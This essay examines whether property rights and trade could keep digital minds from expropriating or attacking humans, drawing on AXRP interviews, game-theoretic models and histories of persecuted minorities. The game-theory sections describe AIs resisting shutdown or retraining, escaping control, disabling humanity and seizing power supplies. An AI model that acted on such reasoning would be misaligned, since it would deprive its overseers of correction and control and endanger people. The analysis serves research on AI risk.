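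Companies that had to pay their AIs could recover the cost of training them only if the AIs chose to give some of the money back. Assadi thinks this would push companies to build loyal AIs. On AXRP, Filan asks why anyone who could make AIs that loyal would need property rights for protection. Assadi replies that later AIs' values may drift as people keep copying and changing them, and that humans will then need institutions that work even if AIs are no longer loyal.

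### What happened under War Communism

Assadi's evidence that expropriation ruins economies comes from Soviet Russia. Between 1918 and 1921, under a policy called War Communism, the Bolsheviks nationalized industry without compensation, requisitioned crops from peasants and abolished private trade. On AXRP, Assadi says industrial output fell by 80%, urban wages by about two-thirds and the grain harvest by 40%, while Moscow and what is now St. Petersburg lost almost 60% of their people.

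Economic historians confirm that Russia's economy collapsed after the Bolsheviks took power. Harrison and Markevich (2012), in *Russia's Home Front, 1914-1922*, find that average incomes in 1917 were no more than 20% below their prewar level, a smaller drop than in France or Germany. Incomes then fell to a level that Europe had not seen since the Middle Ages. By the time recovery was under way, 13 million people had died prematurely.

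It is harder to say how much of this was due to expropriation, because Russia was also fighting a civil war. *Russia's Real National Income*, an early version of the historians' research, describes the worst results as those of War Communism, but the published version, *Great War, Civil War, and Recovery* (Markevich and Harrison 2011), describes them as those of the Civil War. Some of the trouble began earlier. Russia had exported 10 million tons of grain in 1913, and the government expected this surplus to feed the country once the World War cut off exports. Much of it never reached the market, partly because factories had switched to making weapons and peasants could find little worth buying. This fits Assadi's point that people work less when there is less to buy, but it happened before anyone had taken the peasants' land.

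The comparison is also weak because the Bolsheviks took property from people whose work kept the economy going. Retired humans would be more like Russia's foreign lenders, who had supplied $4.5 billion during the World War and did no work in Russia. The Soviet government refused to repay them in 1918, in what was perhaps the largest default until then. It returned to the international bond market only in 1987, with a token repayment, but the country still industrialized and became a nuclear power in the meantime.

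### How much fear it takes to prevent a seizure

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows how large the cost of a seizure would have to be. Suppose humans own a fraction *h* of all wealth and digital minds own the rest. By taking everything humans have, the digital minds would increase their own holdings by *h*/(1 − *h*). But they would also expect to lose an extra fraction *q* of their property to later seizures, and the economy's output, along with the value of what they own, would fall by a fraction *d*. Seizure pays only if

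h/(1 − h) > q + d

| Human share of wealth | Combined loss (q + d) needed to deter seizure |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100% |
| 10% | 11% |
| 1% | 1.01% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% |

When humans own 1% of everything, the prospect of a combined loss of just over 1% is enough to deter the takers. Alaska is in roughly this position, with less than 1% of American wealth. When humans own half of everything, only total ruin would deter the takers. Humans would therefore be in the most danger early on, while they were still rich, and would become safer as their share shrank, though that decline looks bad for investors. Mowshowitz similarly suggests that AIs might coordinate to take human property if humans were not losing it fast enough.

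The model treats digital minds as if they made one decision together. But a gang that owned 1% of all wealth could double its holdings by taking another 1% from humans, so a small loss would not deter it. Other digital minds would have to stop it, and each might prefer to leave that to somebody else.

The model also depends on what digital minds believe a seizure would lead to. If they all see a sharp line between biological and digital minds, they will infer nothing about their own future from the robbing of humans, and *q* is close to zero. If humans do no work, *d* may be close to zero too. If both are close to zero, digital minds gain from seizure however little humans own, unless humans can fight back.

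### Whether digital minds could rob only the useless

Filan objects on AXRP that Alaskans could fight back, and that people in the other states are in much the same position as Alaskans. Humans who produce nothing would be in a different position from the AIs that do all the useful work, so those AIs could take everything from minds that contribute nothing without weakening workers' incentives.

Assadi replies that AIs become obsolete too. One kind of AI may still have jobs when humans have none, but if progress continues, more capable AIs will eventually replace it, leaving it with savings and no job, just like the humans. A rule that lets useful minds rob useless ones is bad for anybody who expects to become useless. Assadi also suggests that some AIs might want to retire and enjoy their money, but does not rely on this, since a company would rather build AIs that keep working.

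Filan finds continued progress plausible, but notes that it could end, leaving a set of best possible AIs with nothing to fear. Assadi answers that fashions and ways of running companies would keep changing, so an AI that was perfect for one fad might be useless for the next. Upgrades could keep AIs from becoming obsolete, but Assadi asks why humans could not be upgraded too. Filan thinks humans would be harder to upgrade, because engineers can design AIs to be upgradable.

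Suppose the strongest AIs had permanent jobs and made up 60% of the workforce, with weaker AIs making up the other 40%. Assadi suggests that the weaker ones might go on strike or demand higher wages if they saw humans lose everything. Even a mild reaction could outweigh the gain from seizing a human share of 1%. If the weaker AIs produced 40% of output and worked 3% less because they no longer trusted their savings to last, output would fall by 1.2%.

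The strongest AIs could respond by robbing the weaker ones too. Filan points out that the strongest AIs could run copies of themselves on the captured hardware, which makes conquest more tempting for AIs than for people. Assadi thinks the weaker AIs might blow up their data center first, leaving nothing to steal. Small, cheap models may also be best for simple, repetitive jobs. If so, the winners would have to build replacements for the AIs they had destroyed.

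Obsolete AIs would be uncertain allies for humans. If they owned 20% of all wealth and humans owned 1%, robbing everyone without a job would increase the workers' holdings by 27%, compared with 1% for robbing humans alone. The alliance would therefore give workers much more to gain from theft, and the obsolete AIs might be too weak to prevent it. Their protection would come from workers who expected to join them. An em five weeks from retirement would have good reason to care about retirees' property, much more than an AI that expected to work for another thousand years.

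### Caplan's objection about repeated chances

Deterrence would also have to last for what digital minds experience as a very long time. In an exchange with Hanson on Econlib in June 2016, Caplan argued that if each generation of ems had a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, the chance per calendar year would be about 40%, because roughly 100 generations would fit into a year. He concluded that humans would probably be wiped out one year into the em era, though his figures give them a 60% chance of surviving the first year and a 36% chance of surviving two. Hanson answered that he had offered "a reasonable hope" and few guarantees.

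Caplan's calculation treats the risk in each generation as independent. But if self-interest restrains ems, generations with the same incentives should mostly make the same choice, and 100 peaceful generations would be good evidence that the next 100 would be peaceful too. The danger would come when the incentives changed, for instance because progress had stopped and ems no longer expected to become obsolete. A society that changes as fast as the one Hanson describes might go through many such changes in a human lifetime.

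### Rules that would leave humans out

Assadi describes secure property as a focal point, a rule that people settle on because each expects the others to follow it. Digital minds could settle on a different rule. Assadi considers three that would exclude humans: property for a single dominant AI, property for minds that are superhumanly good at coordinating, and property for AIs only. Each is more likely to win out if AI improves very quickly.

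If AI research sped itself up enough, one AI system could leave everyone else behind and have no other powerful owners to frighten. Assadi discusses a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth in which the outcome depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. Progress accelerates explosively if *r* is above 1 and fizzles out if it is below 1.

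Suppose AIs do all the research, running on a fixed stock of chips, so doubling the software's efficiency doubles the amount of research they do. With *r* = 2, each doubling of efficiency takes about 71% as long as the one before. If the first doubling took a year, an unlimited number could in theory happen in less than three and a half years. With *r* = 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before.

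Estimates of *r* are usually below 1 in fields with reliable measurements, such as soybean yields, but between 2.5 and 5 for semiconductors. Assadi thinks there is perhaps a 50% chance that *r* has been above 1 for AI in recent years. But AI developers were also getting more chips and data during that time, and an explosion would happen too fast for them to obtain much more of either. Assadi therefore puts the chance of an explosion at 5% to 10%.

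This estimate dates from January 2026, when Assadi could still cite AI's difficulty booking flights as a reason to expect gradual change. It also predates Jack Clark's forecast that AI will probably be able to design its own successor by the end of 2028. Such an AI could do the research described in the model, although *r* might still be below 1.

Property might also belong only to minds that are extremely good at coordinating. People need property rights because they have trouble coordinating, so minds that could coordinate perfectly might not need them and could easily join forces against humans. Assadi doubts that any AIs will coordinate that well. Even fully rational parties can fail to agree when they have private information or cannot bind their future selves. AIs could show each other their code, but neural networks are so hard to understand that this might not prove much.

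AIs could still coordinate far better than humans. Assadi compares this gap to the one between Amazon and someone who sells ice cream on a beach. The seller may never understand Amazon's legal structure or software, but Amazon does not rob them, because both operate under the same legal system and understand its basic rules.

The way people treat animals is less reassuring. Assadi says people don't trade with ants because ants can't understand an offer. If they could, people might pay them to clean the insides of pipes, an example from the researcher Katja Grace. Filan replies that pigs seem to understand something like "don't kill me," and people kill them anyway. If people feared that more capable minds would copy this behavior, they might spare the pigs. But Filan notes that most people who work on AI risk are not vegetarians, although vegetarianism is more common among them than in the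 general population.

Assadi answers that animals do not respect such a rule, and that most humans have never thought about setting an example for AIs, while AIs would always know that better AIs were coming. This is a fair point about the general public, but people who work on AI risk have thought a great deal about more capable minds, and most of them still eat meat. That suggests the fear of being next can be too weak to change behavior, at least when the danger seems distant.

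If AI improved gradually, AIs would have many levels of skill at coordination, and the less skilled ones would have reason to oppose a rule that favored the most skilled. A sudden leap could produce a group so far ahead of everyone else that it did not need their support.

The simplest alternative would be to recognize only the property of AIs. A commenter on *Retiring Humans* argued that robots would have a clear characteristic to coordinate around, unlike any group in present societies. Assadi replies that most natural dividing lines do not lead to war, and that alliances might well include both humans and AIs. The line would be most obvious if a separate society of powerful AIs appeared suddenly. If AIs spread slowly through mixed companies, humans and AIs would own shares in the same firms and depend on the same courts. In Tasmania, where Assadi thinks total expropriation came closest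 to being rational, the two societies had no common legal system.

Humans might be the first to draw a line between themselves and digital minds. In another post on Econlib (2016), Caplan predicts that most people and legal systems would not see ems as human and that a large majority of ems would effectively be slaves. American state laws that deny personhood to AI already make a similar distinction. Assadi warns that AIs without rights would have an obvious reason to unite against humans, and that slave revolts have often led to indiscriminate killing. In 1804, for example, Haiti's ruler Jean-Jacques Dessalines ordered the killing of all the French in the country.

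Even a sharp line between groups can move. Assadi cites Martin Niemöller, the German pastor known for his words about staying silent when the Nazis came for others. Niemöller was an early supporter of Hitler and did not object to discrimination against Jews. He turned against the regime when it began to target Christians of recent Jewish ancestry, some of them in his own congregation. According to Assadi, Niemöller concluded that people who want to be safe should avoid violating the rights of others. But he had trusted the line to hold until the persecution reached his own church, and AIs that made the same mistake would see the danger only after humans had lost their property.

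Humans could make the line harder to apply by keeping their savings in the same funds as obsolete AIs, so that nobody could cancel human claims without sorting through everyone's records. Minds capable of running the economy could probably sort them, but other investors would notice and might object.

### Doubts that superintelligent minds would honor human claims

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the whole approach in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They are not sure there will be many competing AIs, since one could dominate the rest or several could jointly build a successor. Even if there were many, they argue, the AIs could honor one another's property and still take ours, just as someone who sees a farmer collect eggs from a hen does not conclude that the farmer is a thief.

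They add that AIs might inspect each other's minds, or redesign themselves to make their honesty easy to verify, instead of having to judge each other by past behavior. Humans could not take part because they could not tell an honest design from one that would cheat them. Filan similarly suggests on AXRP that an AI could simulate a possible business partner, and Assadi agrees that it would be useful to see whether the partner committed fraud in any of a thousand situations.

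The possibility that AIs could inspect one another's minds is a serious problem for Assadi's argument, because a robbery frightens others mainly by revealing what the robber is like. AIs that could find that out directly would learn nothing new from seeing humans robbed. But they could not inspect minds that did not exist yet, so an AI worried about how its successors would treat it might still want them to grow up in a society that had never robbed its weakest members.

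Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city whose laws give most of the property to mice and require humans to obey decisions that the mice make by running across a board. The humans would predictably end up with nearly all the power, though nobody can say when. The analogy is most convincing when biological humans still own most of the wealth, which is also when the simple model gives them the least protection. It is weaker if the mice own only one small park, because the people in the city would gain little by taking it. The people might leave the park alone for a long time, but the mice could not stop them if they later decided to take it.

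Others doubt that property rights could survive such a large change. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says they have certainly not been that robust historically. Mowshowitz questions whether they would last even under normal conditions, and notes that Trammell and Patel take them for granted in an article that also calls for heavy taxes on wealth. He quotes Ben Thompson, who thinks very capable AI is more likely to escape human control than to obey the property laws of 2025.

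AIs might own a great deal of property, and Assadi expects their concern for it to protect humans. Yudkowsky compares human claims to a crayon-written card waved at the sea. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a legal title has power of its own, but Assadi does not claim that, and the sea has no property to lose. The disagreement is about whether AIs would see an attack on human property as a threat to theirs. *On Owning Galaxies* argues that they would not, because AIs could develop their own system for recognizing property, and humans would not be part of it.

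The same essay points out that human property might not survive even if AI cared about people. An AI that had humanity's interests at heart would have no obvious reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth existed when it took over. It might share everything equally, in which case the rich would lose most of their property and the poor would be better off.

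## The argument that trade keeps relations peaceful

Assadi's argument about property covers humans who have nothing left to sell, whereas Salib and Goldstein rely on trade. They think humans and AIs would avoid war if both sides expected to gain more from future deals than from winning. They argue this using a series of simple games between two players, "humans" and "AIs". The AIs have goals that partly conflict with human ones, and they are too strong for people to switch off reliably but would still suffer losses in a war.

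### Why each side would attack first

Under present law, an AI belongs to the company that made it. If its goals overlap with the company's by only 40%, the company would rather replace it with a model whose goals overlap by 80%, and police and courts would take the company's side if the AI resisted. For the AI, shutdown or retraining means achieving almost none of its goals, so it has a reason to escape. Escaping would turn governments against it, which also gives it a reason to disable humanity permanently.

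In the first game, "attacking" therefore includes shutting down or retraining an AI as well as using violence. Salib and Goldstein give these payoffs, with the AIs' first:

| | Humans attack | Humans hold back |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AIs hold back | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If humans hold back, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with 1,000, although both could have had 3,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening the AIs with punishment would not help, because they already expect humans to shut them down.

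### Why a right not to be shut down falls short

Suppose the law forbids companies to delete an AI. A company could still make the AI work nearly all the time, or give most of its chips to a newer model. Salib and Goldstein give this outcome a value of 1,500 for an AI that obeys and 3,500 for the humans who exploit it. The AI prefers 1,500 to the 1,000 it would get from war, and humans prefer 3,500 to the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone, so there is peace. But if humans left the AI alone out of kindness, it could get 5,000 by attacking them.

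This peace also depends on the exact numbers. In effect, the law takes 1,500 of the 5,000 that humans would win by attacking and gives it to the AI. If attacking alone were worth only 3,999, humans would have to give up at least 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile. That would leave them with less than 3,000, so they would rather not exploit the AI, and the AI would then attack.

Humans might also break their promise. Whatever AIs gain from the right, humans lose, so humans would always be tempted to repeal it. They would be most tempted if they expected AIs to become stronger, because humans might win a war now but lose one later. AIs that expected a repeal would have a reason to attack before it happened.

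### How repeated contracts change the best strategy

A contract never to attack would be worthless, since no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. But courts can enforce small deals, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for time on computers that humans own. An honest trade gives each side a payoff of 3. Without courts, a buyer who takes the goods and refuses to pay gets 5, and the seller gets nothing. With courts, that buyer has to pay damages and legal costs and ends up with only 2.

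Each side gains only 3 from a trade, compared with 5,000 from attacking, but a war can happen only once, while the two sides can keep trading. After 1,667 deals, each side has earned 5,001. If both expect to make at least that many, they do better by trading than by attacking. Salib and Goldstein would therefore let AIs make contracts, own property and sue. They would not give AIs a right to copy themselves freely, improve themselves or keep their abilities private, because any of these could upset the balance of power or leave humans uncertain about it.

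An AI that expects humans to attack should still attack them, so the peace also depends on trust. If future trade is worth V to each side, and each thinks the other will attack with probability p, trading is the better choice when

(1 − p)V > 1,000p + 5,000(1 − p)

If V is 5,001, even a 0.1% suspected chance of attack is enough to start a war. If V is 6,000, peace holds at suspected chances of up to 50%, and if V is 10,000, up to 83%. Salib and Goldstein want to grant the rights early partly for this reason. By giving up the profit from exploiting weak AIs, humans would show that they intend to cooperate with stronger ones.

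The model treats distant gains as equal to immediate ones. Salib acknowledges in *44*, an AXRP episode in which Filan interviews him, that this will be false in the real world. Suppose the two sides make one deal a day, and each day there is some chance that trade will end for good. Trade is then worth 3 divided by that chance, so it is worth more than 5,000 only if the chance is below 0.06% a day, or about 20% a year.

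Impatience works the same way and could be a serious problem with fast minds. At a speed ratio of 1,000, an AI would wait almost three years of its own time between daily deals. If it valued gains 1% less for each year it had to wait, all its future deals would be worth only about 110 in total. Deals would have to be much larger or much more frequent to outweigh the 5,000 from an attack.

### What humans could sell

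The game assumes that humans always have something to offer. Salib and Goldstein think humans might, even if AIs are better at everything, because of comparative advantage. Humans have a comparative advantage in a good if they give up less of other goods to make it than AIs do.

Suppose that in an hour an AI can make 1,000 units of good X or 100 units of good Y, and a human can make 1 unit of X or half a unit of Y. To make one unit of Y, the AI gives up 10 units of X, while the human gives up only 2. The human should therefore make Y and trade each unit to the AI for between 2 and 10 units of X. If they trade at 6, an hour's work earns the human 3 units of X, three times what they could have made alone. The AI gives 3 units of X for half a unit of Y, and would have given up 5 to make it itself.

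Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. Chips that steer repair robots aren't available for finding primes, so the AI might hire people to look after its servers and pay them in vaccine formulas. It would never run out of primes to look for, and the better it got at finding them, the more it would gain by leaving the repairs to people.

This argument works only if the AI is short of something that people don't use up. People can live without advanced chips, but they need energy. An AI short of energy would do the repairs itself, because it would use less energy than a human worker. As Salib and Goldstein admit, it would also have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply.

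### Why an hour of human work might be worth half a cent

Jan Kulveit objects that an AI doesn't have to choose between making X and making Y, because it can start another copy of itself. If, for example, a copy costs $1 an hour to run and makes 100 units of Y in that hour, each unit costs one cent. A human who makes half a unit an hour would still have a comparative advantage in Y, but could earn at most half a cent an hour, or $10 in a working year of 2,000 hours.

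Half a cent would at least buy more than it does today. At the copy's prices, it buys half a unit of Y or five units of X, so the human is no worse off than someone working alone, though food might still be expensive.

Slow partners are also expensive to deal with. Half a cent pays for 18 seconds of the copy's time. If the AI needs longer than that to explain an hour's work and check the result, it loses money even if the human works for free. Filan imagines server racks so delicate that telling a person which parts to sweep, and with which broom, takes more effort than sweeping them. Salib agrees that such costs can prevent trade and that wages could fall below what people need to survive. Kulveit extends the comparison with five-year-olds to work, arguing that nobody could usefully employ them in a modern economy.

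Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, works out what would happen to wages across a whole economy if AI could do every kind of work and computing power kept growing. Wages would converge to the cost of the computing that replaces the worker:

W = A × C

Here C is the computing power needed to do the most demanding job the person can do, and A is the output per unit of computing power. As computing power grows, total output grows but W stays constant, so labor's share of income falls toward zero.

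Comparative advantage doesn't stop AIs from limiting what people can earn. If AIs left some essential jobs entirely to people, output from those jobs would stop growing while AI output kept growing, and this would hold back the whole economy. AIs therefore end up doing every job that growth depends on, much as a large country trading with a tiny one still has to make most things for itself. People can work alongside them, but only for what an AI would cost to do the same work. Some less essential jobs, perhaps in hospitality or the arts, might stay human, but they would pay less than the cost of the computing needed to replace the workers, because otherwise somebody would automate them.

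Restrepo argues that total wages would still be at least as high as before AI, because people could always set up a zone without AI and work there as they used to. But this assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs. People in the zone would also need land and energy, and they would have to outbid AIs for both. Restrepo expects AI to help expand the supply of these too.

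Good wages for humans might not keep the peace, because peace depends on how much AIs would lose if humans were gone. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and that the world's computing power could eventually reach 10^54 operations a second. Eight billion people would then contribute less than one part in 10^26 of total output. In Salib and Goldstein's game, the AIs gain 3 from each deal. If they gained only 0.003, they would need about 1.7 million deals to match the 5,000 they gain from an attack, which would take more than 4,500 years at one deal a day.

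### How long human work could stay valuable

People may want some things because a human made them. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) shows that even a mild taste for such goods could in theory keep labor's share of income high. Let a person's satisfaction be

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L is the quantity of human-made goods. Machine-made goods can provide ten times as much satisfaction, but people eventually have nearly all they want of them. If L stays at 1 and prices reflect how much satisfaction one more unit adds, human-made goods take 9% of spending when K is 1, 52% when K is 5 and 99% when K is 10.

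Forethought still expects labor's share to fall, partly because inventors keep creating new things for people to want. Coca-Cola's original drink made up more than half of American soda sales in 1940 and makes up less than a fifth today, because other companies kept inventing alternatives. Human-made goods also take time to enjoy. Someone who goes to a human concert misses whatever machines could have offered that evening, so most people might not go even if the ticket were free. The essay concludes that a taste for human-made goods will probably slow the decline in labor's share without reversing it.

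People's demand for work done by humans could last as long as there are people, but it would give digital minds a reason to keep the peace only if they were customers too. Brain emulations might enjoy human performers, and Salib and Goldstein speculate that AIs trained on human writing could come to prefer human work for certain tasks. Fast minds would need a strong preference, though, because a one-hour concert would feel about six weeks long to a mind running 1,000 times faster than a human, unless it slowed down to listen.

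A shortage of computing power would help human workers more directly. When a copy costs $1 an hour to run, the human's hour in the example above is worth 1/200 as much, or half a cent. If computing power were so scarce that a copy cost $2,000 an hour, that hour would be worth $10.

Restrepo's figures give a rough idea of how long a shortage could last. A 2023 estimate put the world's computing capacity at about 10^21 operations a second, equivalent to between 1,000 and 100,000 human brains. Matching eight billion brains would take 16 to 23 doublings. Between 1980 and 2007, capacity doubled about every 2.7 years, and at that pace the shortage would last 44 to 62 years. If capacity doubled every year, it would last 16 to 23 years. Better software would end the shortage sooner, since an AI may need much less computing power than a brain does to do the same job.

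Even with plenty of chips, AI might remain bad at some jobs for a while. Salib and Goldstein suggest that human hands may stay better than robots at some delicate tasks, and that training data for some jobs may be hard to get. In Restrepo's model, people with skills that AI cannot yet replace can earn a large premium, but their pay drops suddenly once AI can replace those skills.

Forecasts differ widely on how long this period of mixed work would last. In a survey of thousands of AI researchers, the combined estimate gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2047, but the median date for full automation of labor was soon after 2100. That would leave more than 50 years of mixed work. But the researchers answered in 2023, and AI has taken over a lot of skilled work since then, so both dates may be much too late.

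Salib and Goldstein warn that particular human advantages could expire in years instead of decades. The law could extend them by limiting AI's progress in fields where people still outperform it, but then people would gain less from trading with AIs. AIs might also pay for technology that makes humans more useful, such as brain implants, just as American companies train workers abroad.

### Whether trade keeps countries at peace

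Salib and Goldstein point to research on war as evidence that trade reduces violence. They cite a 1999 review by Katherine Barbieri and Gerald Schneider, which found about twice as many studies linking trade to peace as linking it to conflict.

*The Kantian Peace* (1999), one of the best-known studies, by John Oneal and Bruce Russett, compared pairs of countries year by year from 1885 to 1992. It measured trade as a share of each country's economy and used the figure for the less dependent country, since that country would lose less by breaking off relations. Pairs that traded more had fewer military disputes, even after the researchers allowed for distance, alliances and democracy. These disputes include threats and shows of force as well as wars. In a later book, Oneal and Russett estimated that a large increase in trade (one standard deviation) lowers a pair's yearly risk of a dispute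 by roughly 40%.

It is hard to tell from such data whether trade causes peace, because companies also avoid trading with likely enemies. In 2004, Omar Keshk, Brian Pollins and Rafael Reuveny allowed for effects in both directions and found that conflict reduced trade but trade did not reduce conflict. Oneal, Russett and Håvard Hegre replied in 2010 that trade does promote peace once the model properly accounts for distance and the size of countries.

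A randomized experiment avoids this problem. Before Israel's 2015 election, Saumitra Jha and Moses Shayo gave randomly chosen voters Israeli or Palestinian shares and paid them to trade for up to seven weeks. These voters became around five percentage points more likely to support parties that favored the peace process. Israeli shares had about the same effect as Palestinian ones, which suggests that people become more peaceful when they own something a war could damage. This supports Assadi's argument about property at least as much as the argument about trade.

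Philippe Martin, Thierry Mayer and Mathias Thoenig studied conflicts from 1950 to 2000 and found that two countries were less likely to fight if they traded a lot with each other, but more likely if they traded a lot with the rest of the world. A country with many trading partners loses less by fighting one of them. Digital minds would have billions of other digital minds to trade with, so they would depend on humans less than humans would depend on them.

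### When one side expects trade to end

Extensive trade did not prevent the First World War. Britain was Germany's largest export market in 1913, the year before they went to war, and bought about a seventh of its exports. Salib and Goldstein mention the war as a possible case of a country attacking because it expected a rival to become stronger. German leaders feared that within a few years Russia, which was expanding its army and railways, would be too strong to defeat.

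In *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), the political scientist Dale Copeland argues that trade keeps a country peaceful only if its leaders expect the trade to continue. A country that depends on trade and expects to lose it may go to war to secure what it needs. On this account, Germany's leaders feared that rival empires would shut them out of markets and raw materials. Japan depended on the United States for most of its oil, and attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, a few months after the United States cut off the supply.

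Suppose a country gains 100 if trade continues and loses 150 if it is cut off. If its leaders see a 90% chance that trade will continue, they expect a net gain of 75. If they see a 50% chance, they expect a net loss of 25, even though the country is trading just as much as before.

If Copeland is right, the most dangerous time could come before human work has lost its value. Digital minds would lose little when trade ended, but humans might depend on digital minds for food and medicine and would expect the trade to end. Some humans might want to attack while they still had a chance of winning, and digital minds that expected this might attack first.

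The repeated game also fails to keep the peace if both sides know when trade will end. At the last deal, each side would rather attack for 5,000 than trade for 3. Each would therefore want to attack before the other did, at the second-to-last deal. The same reasoning applies to the deal before that, and so on back to the first.

Filan asks whether people should then avoid finding out how long human work will stay useful. Salib accepts that both sides need to believe trade could go on indefinitely, but would still prefer to know more. Salib hopes early trade would bring AIs under laws that slow their progress, giving humans more time to shape what comes next.

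Fighting could still destroy a lot of resources after trade had lost its value. Salib and Goldstein consider a war that would destroy 20% of all resources and that each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can then expect to get 40% of the original total by fighting, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives each of them more than 40%. If AIs had a 99% chance of winning, they could expect 79.2% from fighting, and they would still do better by keeping the peace and leaving humans with up to about 20%.

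Humans could try to deter AIs from attacking by building a system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips if humans were about to lose a war. AIs would badly need those chips, while most people could manage with ordinary ones. The system would be a much weaker deterrent to AIs that could disable it before attacking or that already had all the chips they wanted.

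## What happened to rich or unneeded minorities in history

Majorities should attack useful minorities less often than useless ones if trade keeps the peace. If shared law does, groups that use the same courts as everyone else should keep their property even after their work loses its value. Economists and historians have studied minorities and fallen elites whose histories can be used to test both claims.

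### Attacks on Jews during the Black Death

The plague killed about 40% of Europe's people between 1347 and 1352. Many Christians accused Jews of poisoning wells, although Jews were dying too. Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama (2019), in *Negative shocks and mass persecutions*, studied why people attacked Jews in some towns but not in others. They found 124 towns with a Jewish community and a usable estimate of plague deaths. People killed or expelled Jews in 58 of these towns (47%).

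Many Jews worked as moneylenders, because the Church restricted lending at interest by Christians. Others were traders or doctors. The researchers expected a deadlier plague to have two opposite effects. It would make people angrier at whoever they blamed, but it would also make credit and trade more precious as the economy collapsed. Their main estimate is

P = 0.831 − 0.009M

where M is the percentage of the town that died and P is the probability of an attack. A town that lost 20% of its people had a 65% chance of attacking Jews, and one that lost 60% had a 29% chance. The straight line hides a rise at the beginning, since the risk climbed to about 80% at a death rate of 16% before it started to fall.

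The link is probably causal. Death rates had little to do with a town's size or trade, and the towns that the plague hit hardest had been no more tolerant before it came. The plague entered Europe through Messina in Sicily and was deadliest early on. Using only the differences in mortality that came from a town's connections to Messina or its date of infection gave a larger effect. Controlling for 27 other characteristics, a large number for a sample of 124 towns, reduced the effect to 0.005 per point.

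The evidence that usefulness protected Jews is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Each extra percentage point of mortality lowered the risk of attack by 1.4 points in towns where Jews lent money, compared with 0.6 points elsewhere. But at zero mortality, the estimated risk was 60 points higher in the lending towns. At a typical death rate of 40%, it was still 28 points higher, and it was lower than elsewhere only where more than about 75% of the population died. People who rely on a lender can also gain from the lender's death, because they owe the lender money.

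It also mattered who was in power. Strasbourg's city council valued its Jewish merchants and lenders and refused to kill them on hearsay. Artisans, who saw Jews as competitors, joined nobles to overthrow the council, and the new government destroyed the Jewish community. The town as a whole may have lost by this, but the people who decided on it did not expect to. A digital majority could likewise include some minds that profit from trading with humans and others that would rather have their land.

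The protection did not last either. Jedwab and colleagues found that the effect of high mortality was half as large over the rest of the century and then disappeared. Roughly 64% of the towns attacked or expelled Jews at some point between 1353 and 1500. Outside help achieved little. In September 1348 Pope Clement VI declared that Jews could not have caused a plague that was also killing them, but 42 of the 58 attacks took place after his declaration.

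### Pogroms in the Russian Empire

A later series of attacks shows more clearly how trade can endanger a minority. In *Middleman Minorities and Ethnic Violence*, Grosfeld, Sakalli and Zhuravskaya (2020) studied pogroms, or mob attacks on Jews, in the Pale of Settlement, the western region where the Russian Empire allowed Jews to live. They divided the region into squares half a degree wide and recorded where and when pogroms occurred between 1800 and 1927.

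In an average year, a square had a 0.5% chance of a pogrom. Crop failures did not raise this chance when politics was calm, and even the great famine of 1891 set off no wave of violence. But during wars Russia was losing, during revolutions and after a tsar's assassination, a local crop failure raised the chance by 2.9 percentage points and a sharp rise in grain prices raised it by 3.8.

The violence occurred mainly in places where Jews dominated moneylending and the grain trade. When a crop failure and high grain prices coincided with political turmoil, the added risk was close to zero in a square with no Jewish lenders and few Jewish grain traders, but the risk rose to 12.5% if all the lenders and grain traders were Jewish. Places where Jews mostly did other work, including other kinds of trade, did not face this added risk.

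Grosfeld and colleagues explain the pattern through debt. Suppose a peasant owes 10 rubles after a bad harvest and offers to pay 12 next year. If the lender expects a 95% chance of repayment, the offer is worth 11.4 rubles and both sides prefer to wait. If a revolution cuts the chance to 60%, the offer is worth only 7.2 rubles, so the lender demands the 10 rubles now, when the peasant can least afford it.

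This fits Salib and Goldstein's claim that peace depends on both sides expecting more deals. But it also means that the closest trading partners can become the first targets once that expectation fails. Jews did not enter these occupations at random, and they might have become lenders in places where people already hated them. The researchers examined violence from before 1800 and other evidence, and concluded that this possibility was unlikely to explain their results.

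Stable government seems to protect minorities more generally. *Jewish Persecutions and Weather Shocks* covers 1,366 persecutions in 936 European cities between 1100 and 1800. Unusually cold growing seasons over a five-year period raised the chance of a persecution by 1 to 1.5 percentage points, from a baseline of 2%. The effect was strongest in weak states and on poor soil, and persecutions became rarer partly because markets became more connected and states stronger. This is another reason to worry about upheavals that happen at digital speed.

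### Why some Indian ports stayed peaceful

Trade has kept the peace for very long periods under the right conditions. *Trade, Institutions, and Ethnic Tolerance* (Jha 2013) compared South Asian towns that had been overseas trading ports in the Middle Ages with similar towns that had not. Between 1850 and 1950, the old ports were five times less prone to riots between Hindus and Muslims, and about 25 percentage points less likely to have had any religious riot. Between 1950 and 1995, they were still half as prone to riots as the other towns.

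Until the 17th century, Muslims had an advantage in Indian Ocean trade because pilgrimage to Mecca connected them to markets across the Islamic world. Hindus could not copy these connections or take them by force, since robbing a merchant did not give the robber use of his contacts in Arabia. Muslim traders could also move to another port if they were attacked. Because any Muslim could join the trade, Muslim traders competed with one another, which kept prices low and gave their Hindu customers a share of the gains.

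The ports might have been more tolerant to begin with, so Jha looked at towns that became ports because the medieval coastline gave them a sheltered harbor. These towns were just as peaceful. So were ports that later silted up and lost their shipping, but modern ports were no more peaceful than other towns. Inland towns where Hindu and Muslim craftsmen competed for the same patrons had more violence.

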